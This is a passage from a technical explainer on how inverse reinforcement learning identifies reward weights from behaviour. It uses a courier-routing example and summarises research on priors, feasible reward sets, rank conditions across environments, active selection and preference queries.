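subject to Σ P(τ)f(τ) = f̄, where f̄ is the average of the feature totals in the demonstrations. When outcomes are certain, the solution is

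P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Different route distributions can have the same feature averages, and maximizing entropy selects one of them. A courier who takes the bridge on 69 percent of trips and the coast on 31 percent has the same average time and distance as one who takes the bridge, valley and coast on 49, 33 and 18 percent. The first distribution has an entropy of 0.62 and the second 1.02, which is the highest possible with these averages. The second is also how the soft-optimal courier behaves.

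Maximum entropy makes the distribution unique, but not necessarily the weights. The distribution is unique because entropy is strictly concave. If two different distributions tied for the highest entropy, their average would also match the features and would have higher entropy than either. The weights are the multipliers on the constraints, one for each feature. When one constraint follows from another, as the courier's average distance follows from the average time, only a combination of their multipliers is determined. Every point on the courier's line therefore gives the same maximum-entropy distribution.

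The original application has this problem too. Ziebart and colleagues fitted weights to the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Their features included the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed category and in each lane category. Every road segment has one type, one speed category and one lane category, so the miles in each of the three lists add up to the trip's length. Adding 1 to the weight on every road type and subtracting 1 from the weight on every speed category therefore leaves every trip's reward unchanged.

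They set the scale by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, or about 55 seconds a mile, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose the road-type weights are −1 for an interstate mile and −2 for a local mile. On that scale, a local mile works out to 111 seconds. Subtracting 1 from every road-type weight and adding 1 to every speed weight fits equally well, but it changes the road-type weights to −2 and −3, which brings the local mile down to 83 seconds.

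The model also has a cost of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, and separate costs for going straight and for four kinds of turn. If every move to a new segment counts as one of these five, the data can't determine the 1.4 seconds either. Adding a second to the cost of each segment and taking a second off the cost of each kind of move changes the cost of every trip by the same amount.

None of this affects the predictions for the existing roads. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 75 percent for maximum margin and 72 percent for simply choosing the fastest route. (The "nearly 80 percent" that Rawat and Rust report is this share of distance. The model matched at least 90 percent of the route on only 53 percent of trips.)

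### Bayesian priors

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution over weights and updates it with the data D:

P(w|D) ∝ P(D|w) · P(w).

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for each state's reward if the analyst knows nothing about the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if most rewards are probably negligible, and a beta prior if a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones.

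If w and w′ both lie in the identified set, then P(D|w) = P(D|w′), so

P(w|D) / P(w′|D) = P(w) / P(w′).

Along an unidentified direction, the posterior therefore has exactly the shape of the prior. Suppose the prior for each of the courier's weights is an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After unlimited trips, the analyst knows that the weights are on the line, but the 95 percent interval for the weight per minute still runs from −0.96 to 0.80. With a prior standard deviation of 0.01, the interval would run from −0.089 to −0.071. This added precision comes entirely from the prior, though it could be mistaken for strong evidence that the courier cares about both time and distance. An analyst can detect the problem by doubling the prior standard deviation and checking whether the interval's width also doubles.

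Many selection rules are equivalent to priors. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim show that maximum margin without its loss term gives the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior, and maximum entropy does so under a uniform prior. According to Ramachandran and Amir, Ng and Russell's original algorithm corresponds to a Laplacian prior when the person acts optimally and the analyst knows the whole policy.

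Choi and Kim also compared methods on simulated grids, using ten trajectories of 50 steps each. On a grid with 36 weights, maximum entropy produced a policy only 0.33 worse than the expert's, but its weight error was 6.05. Maximum margin had a much smaller weight error, 0.85, but a much larger performance loss, 10.74, which Choi and Kim attribute to the small amount of data. Some of the maximum-entropy weight error may be a harmless difference in scale. Still, how well a method copies the expert is clearly different from how well it recovers the weights.

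The small weight errors may also owe more to the prior than to the data. The true weights came from a Gaussian distribution around zero. On a grid with 1,024 weights, the methods that used this kind of prior had errors of 3.1 to 3.2. If the true weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, guessing zero for all of them would give an error of 3.2. (The paper gives 0.1 as the variance, but then the error from guessing zero would be about 10, and 500 recorded steps are unlikely to have reduced it to 3.)

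An analyst who needs a single reward from a posterior can take its mean or its peak. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss. But Choi and Kim give an example with five states in a row where the expert always tries to move right, while the optimal policy for the mean reward stays in the leftmost state once it gets there. This happens because the posterior gives some probability to rewards that don't fit the expert's behaviour, and these pull the mean away from those that do. The peak gives the correct policy in this example. Along an unidentified direction, though, both the mean and the peak depend on the prior.

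### Normalisation

Some researchers fix the length of the weight vector or set one weight to a value such as −1. If the temperature is free, this determines only the scale of the weights. Setting one weight also requires assuming that it isn't zero and that it has the chosen sign.

If the temperature is already fixed, fixing a weight too is a substantive assumption. For the courier with a temperature of 1, setting the weight per minute to −1 forces the weight per kilometre to 1.8. These weights fit the old trips perfectly, but they describe someone who strongly prefers longer distances and would almost always take the motorway.

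### The simplest reward

Another option is to pick the reward with the fewest non-zero weights. For the courier, time alone and distance alone both fit, so this rule leaves a tie. A common substitute that is easier to compute is to minimise the sum of the absolute weights. This favours time, but it would favour distance if the researcher measured distance in metres.

Choosing the reward with the fewest non-zero weights recovers the true reward if every other reward that fits has more of them. Suppose the true reward has k non-zero weights and another reward with at most k also fits. Their difference is an unidentified direction with at most 2k non-zero entries. So if every unidentified direction has more than 2k non-zero entries, the reward with the fewest non-zero weights must be the true one. This condition fails for the courier who cares only about time, because k = 1 and the unidentified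 direction (1, −2) has only two non-zero entries.

The simplest reward can be wrong. The toll driver dislikes both delay and tolls, but a reward with both weights set to zero fits her trips perfectly.

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) apply a preference for simplicity to rewards that change over time, such as those of an animal that explores until it gets thirsty. If the reward can differ at every step, almost any sequence of rewards can be made to fit, so they consider two ways to choose among the sequences.

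The first approach is to minimise the number of times the reward changes. Minimising a count like this is usually hard, but an algorithm that works backwards from the last step solves this problem exactly in polynomial time. It extends the current period for as long as a single constant reward can explain the policy, then starts a new one. Stopping a period early never helps, because potential shaping can adjust the constant reward to match whatever value the person attaches to the states at the end of the period.

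The second is to assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few unknown features, so the method has to find both the features and their weights. If the rewards at successive steps form the columns of a matrix, the smallest number of features is the rank of that matrix. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. This problem is convex, but its solution doesn't always have the lowest rank. Even when it does, the features are not unique, because different sets of features can span the same rewards. The researchers therefore had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them.

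The tests of both methods used five-by-five grids with 50 time steps. With the exact policy, the backward algorithm found all five changes in each of ten random rewards. With estimated policies, it needed 8 million trajectories to do so. It found an average of 3.5 changes with a million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. When data was limited, choosing the simplest reward gave the wrong answer because noise made simpler rewards acceptable.

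For the low-rank method, they learned a reward in an open grid and used it to predict behaviour in two altered ones. The average log-likelihoods, where higher is better, were:

| Method | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
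| Old policy, copied unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward came close to the true one. In the grid with barriers, both rival methods did worse than copying the old policy. But the true reward was a combination of two features, as the low-rank method assumes, and the method used the exact policy.

### Keeping the whole set

A researcher can try to describe all the rewards that fit instead of picking one. For an optimal expert, the *feasible reward set* contains every reward r for which J(r, π_E) = J*(r), where J(r, π_E) is the value of the expert's policy and J*(r) is the highest value any policy can achieve.

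Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli show in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that, when the expert's policy is unknown, the data needed to estimate the set of rewards that make it optimal grows at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even when both the reward and the transitions are linear in known features. Linear features can also reduce the set to the all-zero reward. For example, suppose travel time is the only feature, and a driver takes the faster road at one junction but the slower road at another, where the faster road has a toll. Only a weight of zero makes both choices optimal.

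They propose measuring how badly a reward fits, rather than only asking whether it fits perfectly:

C(r) = J*(r) − J(r, π_E).

C is how much the expert loses according to r. In their example, someone who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and vegetable soup at −1 chooses the muffin. A reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake has C = 0.01, while one that values the soup at 1 and the muffin and cake at −1 has C = 2. The feasible set excludes both rewards, even though the first is nearly right.

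Their algorithm takes a candidate reward, estimates C and accepts the reward if C is below a chosen threshold. For linear rewards, the number of demonstrations required grows with the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states. They prove these guarantees but report no experiments.

A reward can have a low C and still describe the person poorly. Lazzati and colleagues point out that a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has C = 0.01, because the person's choice of the muffin doesn't show what she thinks of the other two. C also shrinks in proportion to the reward, so any reward passes the test if it is scaled down enough. Candidates therefore need to be on a common scale.

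### Using the set to make a decision

To make a decision without knowing which reward in the set is true, a researcher can prepare for the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from what the reward is for. If L(r,x) is the loss from decision x when r is the true reward, they choose the x that minimises

max over r in the feasible set of L(r,x).

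Suppose we want to estimate how much more a person values one policy than another. If the difference ranges from m to M across the feasible set, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which is off by at most (M − m)/2. For the courier, if neither weight is positive, the motorway is worth between 1 less and 1 more than the bridge. The midpoint estimate is therefore 0, with an error of at most 1, whereas an estimate based on an arbitrary point on the line could be off by 2.

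Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a simulated person, Alice, who drives along a road collecting balls, squares and triangles. Given six pieces of information about her preferences, the amount by which she preferred one policy to another could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Their estimate was 0.2, and the true value was 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the information didn't determine which policy she preferred, and a method that returned only one reward would have hidden this. They also prove that, with enough samples, the estimate's error exceeds the worst-case bound by at most ε with high probability. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

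Planning for the worst case can be too cautious, and for some decisions it is hard to compute. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead choose a policy that does well on average across a bounded part of the feasible set. They derive a formula for the average reward in that part and use the policy that is optimal for it.

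The average depends on how the researcher bounds and weights the set. A common choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies over others. For example, suppose a driver can take a ferry, or drive to a junction and choose between a bridge and a tunnel. If the values of the three crossings are independent and uniform, each crossing is the best with probability one third. A policy also specifies what the driver would do at the junction, even if she takes the ferry, so the two policies that begin with the ferry have probability one sixth each, and the two that begin with the road have one third each. Lazzati and Metelli instead weight rewards so that all policies are equally likely before any demonstrations. This is reasonable if nothing else is known, but there is no particular reason to expect real people's policies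 to be equally likely.

### Imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend the feasible set to several people who all make mistakes. For each demonstrator k, the researcher states a limit εₖ on how far that person's policy π_k falls short of the best one. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy

J*(r) − J(r, π_k) ≤ εₖ for every k.

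The rewards must also be non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale. With a finite number of states and actions, all these conditions are linear, so a standard solver can handle them.

If the limits are correct, the true reward stays in the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under the true reward is then nearly optimal under every reward in the set, provided some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal and has a small average limit. They also prove a version in which no demonstrator has to be nearly optimal, as long as the demonstrators' mistakes together rule out all badly wrong rewards.

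A constant reward satisfies every constraint because it makes every policy optimal. To avoid such rewards, the method picks the reward that satisfies the constraints with the largest gap between the demonstrators' average value and the value of a policy known to be bad.

In one experiment, each demonstrator on a 20-by-20 grid knew about only one of 20 shortcuts. Under the learned reward, the policy that was optimal for the true reward scored 0.389 below the best policy with one demonstrator and 0.043 below it with 20. For a maximum-entropy method, this shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method rewarded what the demonstrators did most often, including their shared mistakes. A small shortfall doesn't prove that the learned reward is right, since a constant reward would have none.

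A more informative test, on a small language model, had five demonstrators that could each use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent for maximum entropy and 50 percent for a constant reward.

The main weakness is that researchers rarely know the limits εₖ. The set may exclude the true reward if a limit is too low, or include almost every reward if it is too high. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

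### Copying, predicting and reading priorities

Any weights in the identified set work equally well for copying a soft-optimal person under unchanged conditions, so a simple rule for choosing among them is enough. The choice matters more when the person is perfectly optimal, because the rule must exclude the all-zero reward, as maximum margin does.

The researcher can check whether the choice of rule affects predictions in a new setting. Let a be the difference in features between two new options. The forecast depends on a·w, which is the same throughout the identified set if a·ξ = 0 for every unidentified direction ξ. For the courier, ξ is (1, −2). The motorway differs from the bridge by (−10, 5), so a·ξ = −20 and the forecast depends on the rule. A new road that takes 40 minutes and covers 20 km differs from the bridge by (20, 10), so a·ξ = 0. The forecast is then the same at every point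 on the line: the courier would choose this road over the bridge on 12 percent of trips. When the forecast varies, reporting its range is more useful than reporting any single value.

Reading priorities from a single selected vector is its riskiest use, because the priorities may come from the selection rule. If neither of the courier's weights is positive, time could account for all of the penalty for a trip or none of it. But behavior can reveal some priorities without determining the weights. All the weights that fit the toll driver's trips satisfy w₂ = 10w₁, where w₁ is the weight per minute and w₂ the weight per toll. If she cares about either, avoiding the toll is worth ten minutes to her. These weights give different predictions of what she would do if the government abolished the toll. With weights of −0.1 and −1, she would take the faster road on 73 percent of trips, and with −0.3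 and −3, on 95 percent.

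## Demonstrations and questions that narrow the weights

The courier's old roads left a whole line of possible weights, because every kilometre on them took two minutes. The new motorway breaks that pattern, since it covers 15 km in 10 minutes while the bridge route covers 10 km in 20. Suppose the courier, choosing between these two with a temperature of 1, takes the motorway on 73 percent of trips. The log ratio of motorway trips to bridge trips is then 1, so

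−10w₁ + 5w₂ = 1,

where w₁ is the weight per minute and w₂ the weight per kilometre. The old roads gave 2w₁ + w₂ = −0.2. Only w = (−0.1, 0) satisfies both equations, so this courier cares about time and not about distance.

Estimating the weight per minute takes little data when the data include choices between the motorway and the bridge. After 100 trips on the old roads and 100 of these choices, the standard error was about 0.018. When the coast road instead became a minute faster, the standard error was still 0.054 after 10,000 trips.

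### One reward in two environments

A change of environment can also separate the rewards of successive steps. For example, the driver's choice of route after the new tunnel exit opens would show whether the driver dislikes the tunnel, or enjoys it but dislikes the industrial estate beyond it.

Observing a less patient driver with the same rewards would also settle the question, without any new road. Suppose this driver gives the road beyond the tunnel half weight. If the tunnel is worth −1 and the estate 0, the tunnel trip is worth −1 to this driver, who takes it on 27 percent of mornings. If they are worth 3 and −4, the trip is worth 3 − 2 = 1, and the driver takes it on 73 percent of mornings.

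Cao and colleagues prove a general theorem about two soft-optimal people who have the same reward but different transitions or discount factors. (They could be one person at two different times.) The policy in each environment determines the reward once we know the value function there, so the two expressions for the reward must agree:

σ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = σ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

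On a five-by-five grid with four actions, this gives 100 equations for 50 unknowns, the values of the 25 cells in each of the two environments. Adding a constant c to V₁ and (1 − γ₁)c/(1 − γ₂) to V₂ preserves the equality, because both changes add the same constant to the reward. If nothing else preserves it, the two policies determine the reward up to that constant.

The equations may also have no solution. In that case no single reward explains both policies, so either the two people want different things or the model of how they choose is wrong. With only one policy and an unrestricted reward, some reward always fits.

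### Rank conditions, with and without features

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) turns the theorem into a condition that a computer can easily check. The condition uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action a, with I − γ₁T₁ₐ on the left and I − γ₂T₂ₐ on the right, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. The behavior of two soft-optimal people identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The required rank for the five-by-five grid is 49.

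The rank condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. The condition also held on a ten-by-ten grid where moves went astray 40 percent of the time in one environment and 20 percent in the other. On that grid, changing only the discount factor was also enough. In general, changing the discount factor is enough exactly when a single person's behaviour would identify a reward known to depend only on the state.

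With hand-selected features, there are fewer ways for identification to fail. Let φₐ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors for action a in each state. A change ξ to the weights leaves both people's behaviour unchanged only if there are functions v₁ and v₂ such that

φₐξ = (I − γ₁T₁ₐ)v₁ = (I − γ₂T₂ₐ)v₂ for every action a.

The change must be potential shaping in both environments. In the courier example, changing the weights in the direction (1, −2) has no effect on the old roads, and changing them in the direction (1, 2) has no effect on the choice between the motorway and the bridge. No non-zero direction leaves both unaffected.

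Rolland and colleagues' theorem for linear rewards checks this with a larger matrix:

| Rows, for every action a | Columns for v₁ | Columns for v₂ | Columns for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two environments must agree | I − γ₁T₁ₐ | I − γ₂T₂ₐ | 0 |
| The features must express the change | I − γ₁T₁ₐ | 0 | φₐ |

Suppose there are d linearly independent features. If no weighted sum of them is a non-zero constant, a rank of 2|S| + d determines every weight. If some weighted sum is a non-zero constant, the highest possible rank is 2|S| + d − 1, and reaching it determines the reward up to an added constant. The weights are then determined only up to adding a multiple of the coefficients in that sum, as with the weights on the landmarks in opposite corners of the grid.

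### Things that nobody can influence

Observing people in more environments doesn't always help. Rolland and colleagues prove that if a person's actions can't affect some part of the state, such as the weather, then observing people in any number of environments can't identify an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant. A bonus for sunny days changes none of a commuter's decisions, even if she moves to a rainier city.

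Rolland and colleagues' main example is a firm that decides each year how much to invest. Its state consists of its capital (machines and buildings) and its productivity, which varies randomly. With 20 levels of each, there are 400 states. They compared two environments that differed only in how much productivity varied. The matrix had rank 552, far short of the 799 needed to identify an unrestricted reward.

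They then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of three features: output, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. The true weights were 1, 1 and −1. The larger matrix had rank 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so by the theorem two firms' behaviour determines all three weights exactly.

The negative result doesn't apply to these features because productivity enters the reward only through output, which also depends on the firm's investment. If productivity alone were a feature, its weight would still be unidentified. Leaving it out assumes that the firm doesn't care about productivity for its own sake, which is more plausible than assuming that a commuter doesn't care about the weather.

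The exact result is also more fragile than the rank suggests. If capital is k, the investment rate is a and the depreciation rate is δ, next year's capital is

k′ = (1 − δ)k + ak,

which is the sum of the last two features. The shaping term γk′ − k is therefore a weighted sum of the same two features. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 10 percent depreciation, adding it changes the weights from (1, 1, −1) to about (1, 0.79, −0.1), and a firm with either set would invest in exactly the same way. Varying productivity does nothing to rule this out. If capital followed the formula exactly, the rank could be at most 802, so the last unit of rank probably comes from rounding capital to 20 levels. Comparing firms with different discount factors would separate these two sets of weights.

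Observing behaviour in several environments may be enough to predict it in a new one, even when the reward remains ambiguous. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the observed behaviour gives the right policy in a new environment if and only if observing an agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent in randomly changing directions, so the reward was never identifiable. After observing four agents under different wind patterns, they could predict the optimal policy under any other pattern, and observing more agents added nothing. The firm's behaviour was predictable in the same sense when productivity became much more variable.

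### How different the environments must be

A rank condition is either met or not, which can mislead when data is limited. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two places, only one of which the person likes. In the first environment, her actions have no effect on where she goes. The second is the same, except that one action in the place she doesn't like makes her slightly more likely to stay there.

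The pair of environments satisfies the rank condition however slight this effect is. But if the action raises the probability of staying by only one percentage point, she avoids it about 50.2 percent of the time, given a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1. Someone who prefers the other place avoids it about 49.8 percent of the time, so an analyst would need tens of thousands of choices to tell these two people apart. Their choices differ much more in an environment where anyone in the good place can freely choose to stay or leave. There, she stays 66 percent of the time and the other person 36 percent.

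To measure how different two environments are, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the angles between their sets of potential-shaping rewards. The smallest angle is always zero because both sets contain the constant rewards. The next smallest, θ, is zero if the sets have anything else in common, which is when the rank condition fails. If both people are within ε of optimal under the estimated reward, the loss from using that reward in any other environment is at most a constant times

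ε / sin²(θ/2).

This bound is about 66 times as large at an angle of 10 degrees as at 90 degrees. The constant is usually very large. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one of its factors is 4¹², or about 17 million. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for deciding how much data to collect.

Their simulations are consistent with the comparison. They learned rewards from two agents on a grid, one with wind from the north and the other with wind from the east, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. When the wind was stronger, the two environments differed more, and the learned rewards were closer to the true one and worked better under a south wind. By contrast, a reward learned in only one environment transfers reliably only to environments very similar to it, where even the largest angle is small.

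Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow any reward within a bounded set, so a short list of features may need less variety across environments. A new environment then matters only if it changes the trade-offs between the listed features. Analysts also have to estimate the transitions, and random errors can give the estimated matrix full rank when the true matrix lacks it. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the estimated matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed a multiple of the estimation error. That multiple is about 2.5 for four actions and a discount factor of 0.9.

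### Choosing what to observe

An analyst who can choose the environments can design each one to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights. Suppose a perfectly optimal commuter pays €2 to save five minutes but refuses to pay €4 for the same saving. She values a euro at between 1.25 and 2.5 minutes. The best next toll splits this range in half, at about €2.67. If a euro is worth two minutes to her, she refuses, and the range shrinks to between 1.875 and 2.5. A toll of about €2.29 would halve it again.

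Amin and Singh studied this approach in their 2016 paper on unidentifiability. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of the result, if a person acts optimally and their reward depends only on the state, observing them in suitable environments identifies the reward up to scale and an added constant.

A teacher who already knows the policy can instead choose which demonstrations to show. Suppose the commuter has faced tolls of €1, €2, €3 and €4 to save the same five minutes, and paid the first two. Only the €2 and €3 mornings matter, because they show that a euro is worth between 1.67 and 2.5 minutes, and the choices on the other two mornings follow from that. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest set of demonstrations that implies every constraint the full policy implies. They treat this as a set-cover problem and solve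 it approximately by repeatedly adding the demonstration that covers the most remaining constraints. The resulting set is small, but it can't narrow the weights any further than the full policy would.

For soft-optimal people, the Hessian shows where to look next. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that chooses among a fixed list of environments:

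1. Request demonstrations in each environment in turn, and estimate the weights.
2. Use the estimate to compute each environment's Hessian, which measures how much a demonstration there would reveal about each direction.
3. Request a demonstration in the environment that would add the most information in directions where the earlier ones gave little.
4. Re-estimate the weights and return to step 2.

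Each time the courier chooses between the bridge and a new road, the choice adds (a·ξ)²p(1 − p) units of information along the unidentified direction ξ = (1, −2). Here a is the difference in features between the two routes, and p is the share of trips on the new road. If the new road is the motorway, each choice adds 400 × 0.197, or about 79 units. Another slow road, of 20 km in 40 minutes, adds no information however often the courier uses it, because a·ξ = 0.

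The researchers prove that, after the first phase, the loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on the number of directions identifiable from the environments, not the number of environments. If only one of 100 environments is informative, giving demonstrations in each environment in turn wastes 99 of every 100.

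In one test, simulated agents moved through 100 random mazes with the same three goals. Without the first phase, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. The full algorithm caught up after about 60, so its first phase was longer than necessary. The algorithm often chose unsolvable mazes. An agent that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the non-goal cells.

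The benefit of active selection depends on how much the listed environments differ from one another. In another test, the researchers learned rewards from 100 demonstrations in ten random environments and applied them to 1,000 new ones. When some of the ten were near-duplicates and others unusual, the worst-case loss was 0.126 with active selection, 0.196 with taking turns and 0.244 with a single environment. When all ten were about equally different, the loss was 0.029 with active selection and 0.032 with taking turns.

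Some error remains no matter how many demonstrations the algorithm requests, because the environments on the list may all fail to reveal a weight direction that matters elsewhere. The tests also used simulated agents whose temperature the algorithm knew.

### When the other side responds

In strategic settings, the analyst's behaviour is part of the environment. Suppose a ranger protects two areas, one with three animals and the other with one. A poacher's reward is 0.5 per animal in the chosen area, minus 2 if the ranger is there. If the ranger divides patrols equally, the risk is the same in both areas and doesn't affect the poacher's choice. The poacher goes to the richer area 73 percent of the time, and the ranger learns only the weight on animals. If the ranger instead spends three quarters of patrols in the richer area, the poacher goes there only 50 percent of the time, and the ranger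 can also learn the weight on the ranger's presence.

With only two areas, any single patrol policy gives one equation for the two weights. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, from October 2026, proves that this can harm the ranger's decisions as well as identification. In some games, no matter which single policy the ranger keeps to, no amount of data can guarantee with probability above one half that the ranger's eventual loss will fall below a certain level. The loss arises because the ranger plans patrols using the wrong weights for the poacher.

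The paper's remedy is to vary the patrols deliberately. After a set of exploratory patrols, its algorithm repeatedly fits the poacher's weights and chooses the patrol policy whose next observation should be most informative. The ranger's loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K observations, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case. The proof requires an exploratory phase that grows exponentially with the size of the poacher's weights relative to the temperature. In 50 simulated runs of an anti-poaching game, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including some that had the advantage of observing responses to an equilibrium patrol that the active ranger didn't know.

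### Asking which trip is better

Asking people to compare hypothetical trips costs much less than building a motorway to see whether they use it. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start by asking someone why each goal of a task matters, until they reach fundamental objectives such as saving time or money. They then choose measurable features for these objectives and ask questions to find the weights.

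Each question offers two invented trips. If their features are x and x′ and the person prefers the first, then w·(x − x′) ≥ 0. The answer removes every weight vector on one side of a plane through the origin. The remaining vectors form a region with flat sides, and the next question cuts through a central point of it, so that either answer removes a substantial part. Shi and Knox use existing methods for finding such points, which differ in how they define the centre. The number of questions grows in proportion to

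n log(nR/ε),

where n is the number of features, R the size of the initial region and ε the desired precision.

With minutes and euros, each question can halve the remaining range. If a euro is worth between 0 and 10 minutes, seven questions narrow the range to less than 0.1 minutes. The invented trips can also combine features in ways no existing road does. For example, the courier could answer a question about travelling 15 km in 10 minutes before anyone builds the motorway.

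Shi and Knox report no experiments, and their guarantee assumes that every answer is right. But the questions get harder as the region shrinks, because the two trips become almost equally good. Take a driver with a temperature of 1 whose weights are −0.1 per minute and −0.2 per euro. If she is asked whether she would pay €4.50 to save ten minutes, paying is better by only 0.1, and she gives the right answer 52.5 percent of the time. A wrong answer permanently removes her true weights from the region. She would have to answer more than 1,000 times for the majority answer to be right 95 percent of the time, even if her answers were independent.

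Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict, because each question splits the region of weights that are still possible and some weights fit whichever answer the person gives. But someone who answered by tossing a coin would also end up with precise and consistent weights. Repeating a few questions, or asking some whose answers the current weights already predict, would expose random answering. A model that treats answers as soft-optimal choices would also lower the probability of a weight vector after a surprising answer instead of ruling it out.

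Redundancy can be avoided by letting one feature stand in for others that it causes, but its weight then also reflects preferences about those other features. If speed stands in for fuel consumption, for example, its weight will include the driver's dislike of paying for fuel, and that weight will be wrong when she buys an electric car.

### Instructions that say what matters

People can also say directly which features matter. If the courier says that distance is irrelevant, then w₂ = 0, and the old roads alone give w₁ = −0.1. If the courier says that both features matter, nearly the whole line of possible weights remains.

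*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses this kind of information to teach a robot arm to carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers describing positions and the arm's orientation. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", the language model GPT-4o marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. The reward is a neural network that takes the state and the instruction as inputs, so the method doesn't produce a list of linear reward weights.

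Training combines two aims. The usual maximum-entropy loss makes the demonstrations probable, while a masking loss penalises the reward for reacting to irrelevant numbers:

Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j changed at random) − r(s)|.

Here mⱼ is 1 if the language model marked number j as relevant and 0 otherwise. Many rewards fit a few demonstrations, and this favours those that ignore the irrelevant numbers.

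The simulated people cared about up to five things, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug, each with a weight of −1, 0 or 1. That gives 242 possible preferences. The researchers trained the network on 40 of them, adapted it to 30 others, and checked how often it picked the better of two new trajectories. A network with the same inputs but no masking loss needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

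Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant worked well when the marks were perfect, but it worked poorly with the language model's marks, and more demonstrations made the results worse. Deleting a number that the person cares about amounts to leaving out a feature. The masking loss only discourages the network from using a number marked irrelevant, so if the mark is wrong, the network can still learn to use the number when the demonstrations give strong evidence for it.

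Instructions are often vague. To interpret "Stay away", another language model, GPT-5, compared the demonstration with the shortest path and guessed what the person was avoiding. It included the right instruction among its guesses 76.4 percent of the time. The marks that followed had these average scores:

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were marked |
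|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |

Clarifying the instructions removed many features that had been wrongly marked as relevant, but missed slightly more of the relevant ones. Clarification also depends on the demonstration. If a path avoids both the laptop and the person, "Stay away" could refer to either or both, so features that are hard to separate in the behaviour are also hard to separate in the instruction.

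The method also worked with a real robot. Two experts guided the arm through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. When the robot used the learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories for new preferences, its loss was 45 percent lower than without masking, or 59 percent lower with perfect marks. The researchers could score the robot because they had assigned the experts' preferences, but the experiment therefore didn't show how well the method captures people's own preferences.

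### When the demonstrator is a real person

Combining environments requires the same weights to hold in all of them. The courier's 73 percent on the motorway gave w = (−0.1, 0), but a courier who ignores time, has a weight of −0.2 per kilometre, and gets an extra 2 from driving on any motorway would choose it equally often. With only two equations for two weights, the analyst could not tell these couriers apart. A second motorway, 20 km long and taking 15 minutes, would distinguish them, because the courier who cares only about time would choose it over the bridge on 62 percent of trips and the other courier on 50 percent. Analysts should therefore observe more situations than the rank condition requires when they can.

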